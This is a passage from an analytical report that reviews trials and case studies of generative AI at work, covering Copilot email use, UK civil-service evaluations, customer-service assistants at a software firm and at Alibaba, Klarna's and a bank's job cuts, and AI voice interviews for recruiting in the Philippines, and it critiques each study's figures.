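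The typical participant had only one close co-worker with a Copilot licence, which would make it harder for a team to change its habits. If this were the obstacle, tasks should have changed more in teams with more licences, but the researchers found no significant difference. Even in the better-supplied half of the sample, though, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had access on average, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole department gets the tool.

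Copilot use varied widely between firms. The average participant used it in 6 per cent of weeks in one firm and 75 per cent in another. A worker's firm accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in use, compared with 12 per cent for the worker's previous habits with email, meetings and documents. Industry alone accounted for less than 5 per cent. The researchers suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but they could not observe either. In Denmark, workers also use chatbots more when their employer encourages it. These are correlations, but they suggest that access to a tool does not change jobs by itself.

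### The British government's trials

The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave the same product to 20,000 public employees in 12 organisations. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). That is just over two hours a week, close to the saving in the randomised trial. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the 26 minutes are the users' own estimates for all tasks, not only email, and there was no comparison group.

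Two departments that took part published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the more useful for separating gross from net savings. It covers 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70 per cent of which went to volunteers. For one week, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected the savings by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

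Suppose an official spends half an hour generating an image for a slide with Copilot and thinks that drawing it would have taken two hours. The diary shows a saving of an hour and a half. But if the official would otherwise have left the slide without a picture, using Copilot added half an hour of work.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After correcting for unused output | After also correcting for extra tasks |
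|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Creating pictures | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

For data analysis and editing, most of the apparent saving disappears, mainly because users were doing tasks they would not otherwise have done. The last column may understate the value of this extra work, since someone who reads a summary of a report they would never have opened still learns something. But it is the right column for measuring time freed for other work.

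The figures still depend on 300 diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent, and on people's guesses about how long work would have taken without Copilot. To check them, the department watched 11 people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for those without, and did it more accurately. In Excel, however, Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes, although people had reported a large time saving on data analysis in their diaries. Copilot users made slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5. Each group had only two or three people, so these results are little more than anecdotes, but they suggest that users may feel helped by a tool that is slowing them down.

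The department found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, but it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. In interviews, some users said they had spent the saved time on policy and strategy, while others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk.

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to improve on this by adding a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 head-office staff who had Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025, and 2,535 colleagues who did not. It reported that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the analysts adjusted statistically for differences between the groups. Without adjustment, the difference was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, type of job and health raised it only to 11, but it rose to 19 when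 they adjusted for interest in AI.

The department argues that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides some of the benefit. That may be true, but the size of the jump means that nearly half of the estimate depends on one survey question about attitudes. Staff answered it after months with or without Copilot, and using the tool may itself have made people more interested in AI.

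The 19 minutes are also hard to interpret. They are an average of estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. If each estimate is a saving per day, a user who did all eight tasks would save 155 minutes a day. Yet when the department asked users directly, only 30 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. The estimates also include a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task on which users at the Department for Business and Trade lost time. The comparison probably reflects, in part, differences between the two groups' jobs.

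Among those who saved time, 89 per cent said they put it into other work tasks, and about 60 per cent said they used it to improve their work or to plan. Many described moving from administration to projects and strategy. Their accounts match the claim that automation frees people for judgement, and need not conflict with the randomised trial, whose logs would not record time spent thinking about strategy. But "other work tasks" could include clearing more email as well as advising a minister, and respondents could choose as many answers as they liked. The interviews suggest that Copilot did not reduce their overall workload.

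### When the recipient does the work

All these studies measure the person who has the tool. An employee who uses Copilot to turn three bullet points into a four-page memo may save half an hour, but if five colleagues each spend ten minutes finding the three points again, the firm loses 20 minutes overall. If the memo is also wrong, someone has to notice and either fix it or send it back.

This would look like a success in the trial's logs. It would look like an even bigger one if some of the colleagues were in the comparison group, since their extra reading would make Copilot users seem quicker. The effect on any one colleague was probably small, because each large firm had at most 300 licences, but it could be much larger where everyone has the tool.

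Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford, including Kate Niederhoffer and Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, popularised the name "workslop" for such material in a *Harvard Business Review* article in September 2025. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, and 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month. These recipients estimated that it made up about 15 per cent of the content they received at work, and that each instance took them almost two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected.

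These estimates can't all refer to the same kind of message. Workers in the Copilot trial read about 157 emails a week. If 15 per cent of those were workslop and each took two hours to deal with, they would take up 47 hours a week, more than a full working week. The estimate of $186 a month implies only two or three instances a month. Respondents probably counted any lazy message when they estimated the share, but thought of the worst one they remembered when they estimated the time.

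There are other reasons not to rely on the cost estimate. Recipients often have to guess whether AI wrote something. Colleagues also sent each other poor work before 2022, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. It also leaves out the time senders saved, so it can't show whether the firm lost overall. BetterUp sells services to employers, so it benefits if they believe they have this problem. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers have received poor work they blame on AI, but its estimate of the hours lost is weak.

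The incentive behind the problem is easier to believe in than the cost. Armstrong and Shah point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2026) that a worker can use AI to produce something that looks impressive but contains errors, and that colleagues who trust each other's work will seldom trace the errors back. In the 2023 consultants' experiment, for example, graders found AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks, like those that keep airport security screeners attentive. This might work, but the checks would be another new task and would use up some of the saving.

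### What firms changed

In the Copilot trial, firms gave workers a tool but didn't redesign their jobs. Armstrong and Shah, who led a working group at MIT, studied what companies did when they set out to change the work. Between 2023 and 2025, the group interviewed people at more than twenty companies, most of them large and established, in health care, retail, manufacturing, finance, insurance and property. The interviewees were often managers rather than the staff whose jobs had changed, so the study is better evidence of what firms were trying to do than of how it felt to work there. Google helped fund the project.

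Many of the companies described what Armstrong and Shah call the bottleneck problem. Experts face more and more tasks that need some skill but are much the same each time, and these crowd out the harder work the firm values them for. Older software couldn't help because the tasks vary slightly. A lawyer may have to find similar but not identical clauses across thousands of documents, and a personnel officer may get the same question about leave from 50 people whose circumstances differ slightly.

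Firms usually had the model write a first draft and a person review it. A large retailer had a model write titles and descriptions for products on its website. The investment firm MFS used one to draft answers to questionnaires from prospective clients. Staff had previously assembled these answers by asking experts around the firm. An insurer wanted its field staff to check a summary prepared by the software instead of searching through manuals themselves.

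Making language models useful took firms longer than buying licences. Staff at one insurance company proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and the company adopted about 30. The drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to cut the time it took to prepare a new drug application from about six months to three or four. Its first attempts failed and it nearly gave up, but it then improved the tool in two-week rounds until it was usable. The projects that lasted tended to address a problem the firm had already been trying to solve, combine the language model with other software, and involve people who knew the work.

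Removing tedious work sometimes also removed useful contact between colleagues. Before MFS and Bristol Myers Squibb used AI, the person preparing a document had to ask colleagues what they knew. That is slow, but it is also how people learn what others in the firm do. One financial company told the researchers it feared that teams were collaborating less as they used more AI. Someone who used to talk to a dozen experts can end up working alone on a draft. This may be quicker but less pleasant, and may leave that person less able to judge the next draft.

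Managers often quoted the hours that a tool saved, but those figures didn't show what employees did with the time. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for measuring the value of general tools that staff could use as they liked. One manufacturer had stopped trying to measure productivity gains from individual AI tools because too many other things affected its output. Most of these companies had no way to check whether their staff now had more time for decisions, though firms that say so may well be right.

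### What became of the jobs

Across the companies, Armstrong and Shah saw work shift from doing tasks to supervising software that does them. They compare the new role to that of pilots, who spend much of a flight monitoring the autopilot, and machinists, who used to operate a mill by hand and now watch it follow a program. Some of the jobs they describe are ones firms would need if their projects succeeded, so the shift is partly a forecast.

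Supervising automated systems can be good or bad work. Nuclear control-room operators are well paid and do work most people would call interesting, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Office work could go either way. Someone at Bristol Myers Squibb who decides whether a draft represents the trial data correctly, and is accountable for that decision, needs a lot of judgement, while someone who approves 400 product descriptions a day is doing a new kind of repetitive text processing. Both are "humans in the loop", so the term is little help in telling whether a job has improved.

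The better kind of supervision requires people who already know the subject. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could prepare a drug application by relying on human experts but not on an AI draft, because a novice couldn't tell whether the draft was right. Similarly, among the accountants, experienced staff were better at deciding when to step in. Tools that answer beginners' questions may instead help beginners most. A firm could therefore lower the skill one job requires and raise it in another, depending on what it uses the software for.

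The researchers saw no significant layoffs linked to the tools. They caution that large old firms change slowly, and that newer competitors might organise the same work with far fewer people. Some software engineers said coding assistants let them finish a week's work in a fraction of the time. Armstrong and Shah note that this might suggest smaller teams, but other organisations said they would use the time saved to work through a backlog of projects. Hiring of junior software staff had slowed, though it was unclear whether firms were responding to what AI could do or to what they expected it to do. When the interviews ended, companies had only begun to discuss agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The study therefore offers little guidance on how much supervision firms will want from people once agents do more of the work.

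Several of these companies planned to have software answer common customer service questions and leave the difficult ones to staff. Whether that improves the job depends on how well staff cope with taking only difficult calls.

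## Customer service: helping agents, or leaving them the hard cases

Firms use language models in customer service in two main ways. Some keep a person on every query and have the software suggest replies. Others let the software answer the easy queries alone and pass the rest to staff. Managers say both free people for harder work, but the designs change the job differently and favour different workers.

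### Suggested replies at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of suggested replies, covers 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The tool that suggested their replies was older than ChatGPT. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

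The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It read each chat live and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions. Its developers had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. They hoped it would learn habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before proposing a solution.

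Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before they could use the tool, and only two trainers ran the sessions, so members of the same team received the tool months apart. About 5 per cent of a typical team had it in October 2020, and about 70 per cent had it by January 2021. This staggered rollout allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Simply comparing agents with and without the tool would have overstated its effect, because those who received it were already faster. They resolved 2.0 issues an hour before the tool arrived and 2.5 with it, while agents who never received it resolved 1.7.

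After adjusting for such differences and for experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent. Managers chose who went to training and when, so the rollout wasn't random. A randomised pilot in August 2020 gave similar results, but it involved only about 50 workers.

This is closer to a net saving than a gross one, because chat time includes the time agents spent reading and correcting suggestions. In a 40-hour week, an average agent would resolve about 91 issues instead of 79. Agents therefore used the time saved on each chat to handle more chats, which is the same kind of work.

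Agents also seem to have worked slightly more intensely. The average chat became 8.5 per cent shorter, but agents handled about 15 per cent more chats per hour, so they must have handled more of them at once. These averages imply that an agent went from about 1.7 simultaneous chats to 1.8. Bonuses for meeting targets made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay, so agents may have earned more at first. But managers told the researchers that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them.

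The tool helped agents diagnose problems as well as type replies, so it did more than take over the easy part of the job. It shortened the most common chats, about payroll, taxes and account access, by around 10 per cent, and moderately rare ones by 14 per cent. Agents gained more from help with problems they seldom saw, because even a new agent knows how to reset a password.

That may explain why weaker agents gained most. The lowest fifth, ranked by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36 per cent more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. New agents reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months with the tool, compared with eight to ten months without it.

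Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the best agents, yet these agents followed the tool's suggestions more often as the months passed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them stopped making the effort to write a better reply when the tool had already suggested an adequate one. If so, this is a mild form of over-reliance, and it could eventually make the tool worse, because the best agents' chats train later versions.

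### What happened when the tool was down

The assistant occasionally crashed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers test whether agents had only been copying from it. If they had, they should have returned to their old pace during the crashes.

During these outages, agents who had used the tool for about three months still finished chats faster than before they received it. Those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This suggests that agents learned by trying out the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

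The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The estimates also cover only speed, so agents may have worked quickly without the tool but solved fewer problems. But the result differs from the one at the accounting firm where staff lost skills after handing the work to software. The support agents still had to conduct every conversation themselves, which may be why they learned.

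The job also seems to have become less unpleasant. Customers wrote more politely, and the share of chats in which they asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 per cent. Fewer new agents quit, though the firm may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could have handled the same queries with about 12 per cent fewer hours. They had no data on whether the firm later employed fewer people. One manager told them that some contact centres now ask their most skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This new task requires judgement, but a centre presumably needs far fewer reviewers than agents.

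### Alibaba: better ratings, but as many repeat contacts

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment with a similar tool in faster work. It covered 5,940 agents at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had all been in the job for less than a year. The average chat took under eight minutes, and agents usually handled two or three at once. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a randomly chosen half had an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen language models. It suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

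Agents who were offered the assistant identified the problem 7.9 per cent faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1 per cent, or about five seconds, shorter. At roughly 20 chats a day, an agent would save less than two minutes, which leaves practically no time to move to better work.

Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.46. These are intention-to-treat effects, which include every agent offered the tool, whether or not they used it. On an average day agents used its suggestions in 29 per cent of their chats, and nearly a fifth of them never used it. For an agent who went from using it in no chats to using it in all of them, the estimated effects are about four times as large, with chats 4.1 per cent shorter and ratings 0.18 points higher.

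After about 38 per cent of chats, the customer came back about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change this rate. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave agents no new powers. Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer stayed the same throughout. An agent who sees within seconds that a customer deserves a refund still can't give one if the rules forbid it. A firm that wants its agents to exercise judgement may therefore have to give them more authority as well as new software.

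Agents were not very selective about which suggestions they used. At the end of each chat they recorded what the problem had been, so the researchers could check whether the assistant's diagnosis matched the agent's. The weakest fifth of agents used 40 per cent of the suggestions that matched and 37 per cent of those that didn't. A mismatch doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong, but a careful reviewer would presumably have rejected more of the mismatched suggestions. Agents also sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and warn that it may explain novices' gains in controlled experiments, in which case those gains reflect automation rather than learning.

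As at the software company, weaker agents gained most. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into five groups by their ratings in the month before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the lowest group. It lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest group, where the share of customers who came back within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Agents had received only about 30 ratings each on average, so some in the lowest group had probably just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway. Comparing them with equally low-ranked agents who lacked the assistant should correct for this. But ratings in the lowest group rose by only 0.80 points in total among agents with the assistant, so an estimated effect of 0.81 implies, surprisingly, that similar agents without it didn't recover at all. Some of the estimated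 gain at the bottom may therefore be ordinary recovery, and some of the estimated loss at the top may be ordinary slipping back. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who checked for this problem, also found slightly lower quality among the best agents.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine. When these agents used it, they spent more time in their other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of the conversation, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Some of this evidence is only weakly significant. But the best agents used the assistant less than others, so heavier reliance on it is unlikely to explain why their ratings fell.

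### When software takes the easy queries

Taobao already uses the second design, in which software answers what it can and agents handle the rest. Its customers reach a person only after a chatbot has failed to solve their problem.

Suppose a firm receives 100 queries, of which 70 are easy and take 4 minutes each, and 30 are hard and take 15 minutes each. A chatbot then takes over 60 of the easy ones.

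| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries left for staff | 70 (280 minutes) | 10 (40 minutes) |
| Difficult queries left for staff | 30 (450 minutes) | 30 (450 minutes) |
| Total staff time | 730 minutes | 490 minutes |
| Average time per query | 7.3 minutes | 12.25 minutes |
| Share of staff time on difficult queries | 62% | 92% |

The chatbot handles 60 per cent of the queries but saves only a third of the staff time. The remaining queries require 490 minutes of work, so the firm still needs nearly seven of its ten agents. A manager who counts queries might conclude that four are enough, but four agents could supply only 292 of those minutes.

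The total time spent on difficult queries is still 450 minutes, even though staff now spend almost all their time on them, which looks like the promised move to judgement. If the firm cuts staff to match, each remaining agent spends more time on difficult queries, but the team's total stays the same. If it keeps everyone, they could spend 23 minutes on each difficult query instead of 15. Customers might then get better answers, but the firm would not save on wages.

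Agents also get less rest between hard queries. Before, seven queries in ten were easy, so an agent who had just dealt with an angry customer could expect a simpler query next. Now three in four are hard. A firm that still judges agents by average handling time would see that average rise by 68 per cent, even though they handle each kind of query as fast as before. A query can also take a long time without requiring judgement, if the agent spends most of it waiting for another department.

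The saving shrinks further, from 240 minutes to 180, if 10 of the chatbot's 60 customers end up with a person anyway and each takes 6 minutes, partly because they have to explain everything again. Tools that prepare a case for staff can also leave them with work to do. DigiconAsia describes interviews at a Chinese utility's call centre, where an AI assistant had trouble with accents, fast speech and strings of numbers. One employee said it "gives phone numbers in bits and pieces", so the employee had to type them in.

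### Who gains when only the hard part is left

*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment run with a company that sells credit cards by phone. (The full study, with Nan Jia as first author, appeared in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2024.) The experiment tested what happens to people when software takes over the repetitive part of a call. A bot called prospective customers and found out whether they were interested. A person then tried to persuade those who were.

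*AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) presented its experiment well before ChatGPT came out. The bot followed a script for a stage of the call that the company had already reduced to set steps. The results are therefore better evidence of what people do once the easy part of their job is gone than of what software can now take over. A current language model could probably answer many of the questions that this bot had to leave to people.

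*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), from Temple University's Translational Research Center, summarises an experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers either to a bot and an agent, who split the two stages of the sale, or to an agent who handled both. The researchers measured creativity by whether agents could answer questions that the bot's training didn't cover. Agents who worked with the bot answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold nearly twice as many credit cards.

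This is one of the clearest cases of work shifting towards judgement. Without the bot, agents spent most of their time trying to reach people, who often hung up, but with it nearly all their calls were real conversations. They had to work out what each customer was worried about and find an answer that wasn't in the script.

But skilled agents benefited much more. MSI's *How and When Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2024), a summary of a talk by Luo, reports that the bot increased creativity more among higher-skilled agents. In interviews, skilled agents said the work had become harder but more enjoyable. They used what they learned from customers to write new scripts. Less skilled agents faced the same demanding customers but didn't know how to persuade them, and they described feeling nervous, demoralised and rejected. Most skilled agents wanted the bot to do more,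 while many of the others wanted its role to stay the same.

It is less clear whether the weaker agents actually sold less. Luo and colleagues write that all groups performed better with the bot, but also that the weaker agents' complaints about being less successful matched the sales results. Only 40 agents took part, so a few unusual ones could have affected the comparison between skill levels.

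The two designs therefore tend to help agents at opposite ends of the skill range. An assistant that suggests replies gives beginners some of what the best agents know, while a bot that handles the easy stage removes work that beginners could already do. Fewer people can then do the job, as in Autor and Thompson's model. A firm could combine the designs by giving suggestions to the people who take the difficult calls. Alibaba did this, but the benefit was small.

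Early calls can also require more skill than they seem to. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay overdue consumer loans. Handing the calls to people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. Yet a year later, borrowers whom the AI had contacted first had repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss further payments. The researchers suggest that a promise to a machine may feel less binding. A firm that counted only the calls its software completed would overlook these losses.

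### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known example of a firm replacing customer service staff with a language model. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant using OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent.

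The 700 was Klarna's estimate of how many people would have been needed to do the same work, and outside contractors employed many of its agents. Later accounts, such as Chum's (2026) *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, wrongly describe the 700 as dismissals. The estimate is also hard to interpret, because if the two-thirds of chats that the assistant took were mostly easy, they made up much less than two-thirds of the work. The fall from 11 minutes to two may likewise come from comparing all the queries that people used to handle with the simpler ones that the assistant could finish.

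In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said the company's workforce had shrunk by about 40 per cent. He attributed this partly to investment in AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze (新浪网, *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna*, 2026). The figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't measure how many customer service jobs the assistant replaced.

That same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The company began recruiting people for flexible, remote customer service work so that customers could always reach a person. Chum reports that Klarna had found it needed experts for complicated cases. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* listed Klarna among companies rehiring after AI fell short of expectations.

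Klarna kept the assistant, however, and only corrected how it divided queries between software and people. In November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it first announced the replacement. The people it hires may well get the cases that need judgement, but a policy of keeping a person available doesn't guarantee them the time or authority to resolve them.

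In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed its decision and apologised. It admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

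Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each, or nine per working day. Unless the bot also removed other work, each call would have to take most of an hour to fill a full-time job. If the bot mainly handled short, simple calls, it saved even less staff time than the number of calls suggests.

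## Recruiters: software conducts the interview, people decide

Call centres lose so many staff that they recruit all year round. Some estimates suggest that up to 60 per cent of American call-centre workers leave each year, and that the rate in the Philippines is similar. Recruiters there repeat much the same short interview, which makes it an obvious task to automate.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what happens when software conducts the job interview and a person still decides whom to hire. They ran the experiment from March to June 2025 with PSG Global Solutions, which fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

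### How PSG divided the work

PSG received 70,884 applications during the experiment, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned about 60 per cent of eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 20 per cent to a human recruiter, and let the other 20 per cent choose between the two. The agent combined speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice. It began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

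Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics, such as whether the applicant could commute, what jobs they had done, how much they hoped to earn and when they could start. Both could ask follow-up questions, for instance about a gap in employment. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants who completed it then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills.

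A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer. The voice agent collected answers but didn't rate anyone. Recruiters still had to judge each candidate, but this was simpler than choosing between two good candidates for a single post, because PSG's clients always needed more staff and anyone who met the standard could get an offer.

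### More hires from the same number of applicants

In a survey, 61 per cent of PSG's recruiters predicted that the agent's interviews would be worse than human ones, and only 15 per cent thought they would lead to more job offers. In fact, the agent's interviews were better and led to more offers.

| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
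| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent. These figures count everyone assigned to the agent, including applicants whose interviews failed. In about 5 per cent of the AI interviews the researchers could examine, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in another 7 per cent the system broke down.

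The retention figure is higher because more people started work, not because the new employees were more loyal. About 82 per cent of those who started were still there a month later, whether software or a person had interviewed them. That is still a good result, since lower hiring standards would probably have brought in people who left sooner. A later revision, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the hired workers' productivity did not fall.

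Applicants seemed content with the change. They rated their likelihood of recommending the company at an average of 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender (3.3 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent after a human interview). However, only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the 6.0 per cent represents about 20 people.

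When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, because the AI was available at any hour. Applicants who chose it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, which could matter if employers start to treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering a choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

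### Better information, or fewer early rejections

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers mainly to better information. In the transcripts, AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human ones. Applicants also had more exchanges with the AI agent than with human interviewers and asked it fewer questions. In human interviews, all three of these features were associated with a higher chance of an offer.

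That last link may run partly in the other direction. A recruiter who has decided against a candidate has little reason to finish the guide, so a short interview may result from a rejection rather than cause it. The number of topics also stopped predicting offers once the researchers adjusted for test scores and other differences.

The transcripts suggest another explanation. Human recruiters turned the applicant away during about a quarter of their interviews, for example because the person lived too far from the office, while the voice agent did so in only 7 per cent. Some of the people it kept talking to may have gone on to pass the test and get a job. If so, part of the gain came from removing a decision that recruiters used to make mid-interview. The interview therefore combined routine work with many small judgements about whether to continue, and the software made those judgements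 differently.

It is also hard to say whether recruiters made better decisions or only had better material. In the human condition, they assessed only interviews they had held themselves, while in the AI condition they assessed interviews they had not taken part in. The experiment therefore changed both who held the interview and whether the assessor took part. A recruiter who has not spent 15 minutes with an applicant may be fairer, or just more lenient. Having a second recruiter assess recordings of human interviews would help to separate the two effects.

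Even so, the result bears on Garicano's idea of a strong bundle, in which doing one task makes a person better at another. If recruiters needed to conduct the interview to judge the applicant, separating the two tasks should have led to worse hires, but the hires were no worse on PSG's own measures.

### What recruiters did with the interviews

Recruiters gave less weight to the interview score, and more to the language test, when the agent had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to PSG's offices, where recruiters had to record their scores, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points if a recruiter had conducted the interview and by 4.4 points if the agent had. For the language test, the effect was 10.8 points with a recruiter's interview and 13.6 with the agent's. Adjusting for differences between recruiters,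 jobs and applicants makes the shift smaller. The effect of the interview score is then 10.0 points for recruiters' interviews and 7.1 for the agent's.

This is odd if AI interviews were more informative, because better information should count for more. Perhaps recruiters trust what they hear in person. Jabarian and Henkel found that the shift was larger among recruiters who said interviews mattered more than tests, which fits that explanation. But recordings may also make it harder to tell applicants apart. The scores for AI interviews were not much help in choosing between applicants, because recruiters gave 68 per cent of these interviews the middle score, compared with 54 per cent of their own, and gave far fewer the lowest score.

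The trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), set out the main comparisons in advance. It did not include the analysis of test scores because the researchers didn't yet know whether PSG would share them. This finding is therefore more tentative than the effect on offers.

The software standardised the interviews more than the decisions. Among walk-in applicants, some recruiters made offers to hardly anyone and others to nearly half. Recruiters who made many offers after their own interviews usually made many after the software's too. Local differences in applicants and jobs explain some of this variation, but whether someone got an offer may still have depended partly on which recruiter reviewed the file.

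### Where the recruiters' time went

The experiment shows that software can conduct the interview, but not how much time this freed, because Jabarian and Henkel measured calendar days rather than hours of work. Among successful online applicants, the median time from first interview contact to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 when the agent held the interview. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took 22 days instead of 19, though the difference is only weakly significant. The agent could interview applicants immediately, but they then had to wait for a recruiter to review their files.

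As with the accountants' monthly close, elapsed days don't show how long anyone worked. The researchers asked recruiters whether AI interviews took more time and effort to assess than their own, but the 2025 paper doesn't report the answers.

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs $1.30, using the lowest of three assumed software prices. At a saving of $1.18 per interview, a firm would recover the $10,000 set-up cost after about 8,500 interviews. But this saving leaves out the extra time a recruiter needs to review an interview they didn't conduct. If that review costs about half as much as a human interview, the saving disappears. At the highest of the three software prices, an AI interview costs more than a human one even before any review.

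The paper also does not report what happened to the interviewing jobs. Recruiters may have reviewed more applicants, spent longer on each or moved to other work, and PSG may have needed fewer of them. In the survey, 68 per cent of recruiters expected AI to have a major impact on them personally over the next 20 years, but only 12 per cent thought it would help them more than it hurt.

The setting also favours automation. PSG recruits large numbers of people for similar jobs, using a set list of questions, and counts a hire as a success if the person starts work and stays a month. Interviewing a finance director is different, partly because a good candidate may use the interview to decide whether to take the job. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist. That can't have affected the random assignment, but it is a reason to want a similar trial at another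 company.

### When the software also gives advice

PSG's recruiters had to form their own opinion of each interview. Many hiring tools instead score or rank applicants, so the person in charge can simply agree. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment from before language models came into general use, tested whether recruiters still make an effort when they receive such advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm of varying quality.

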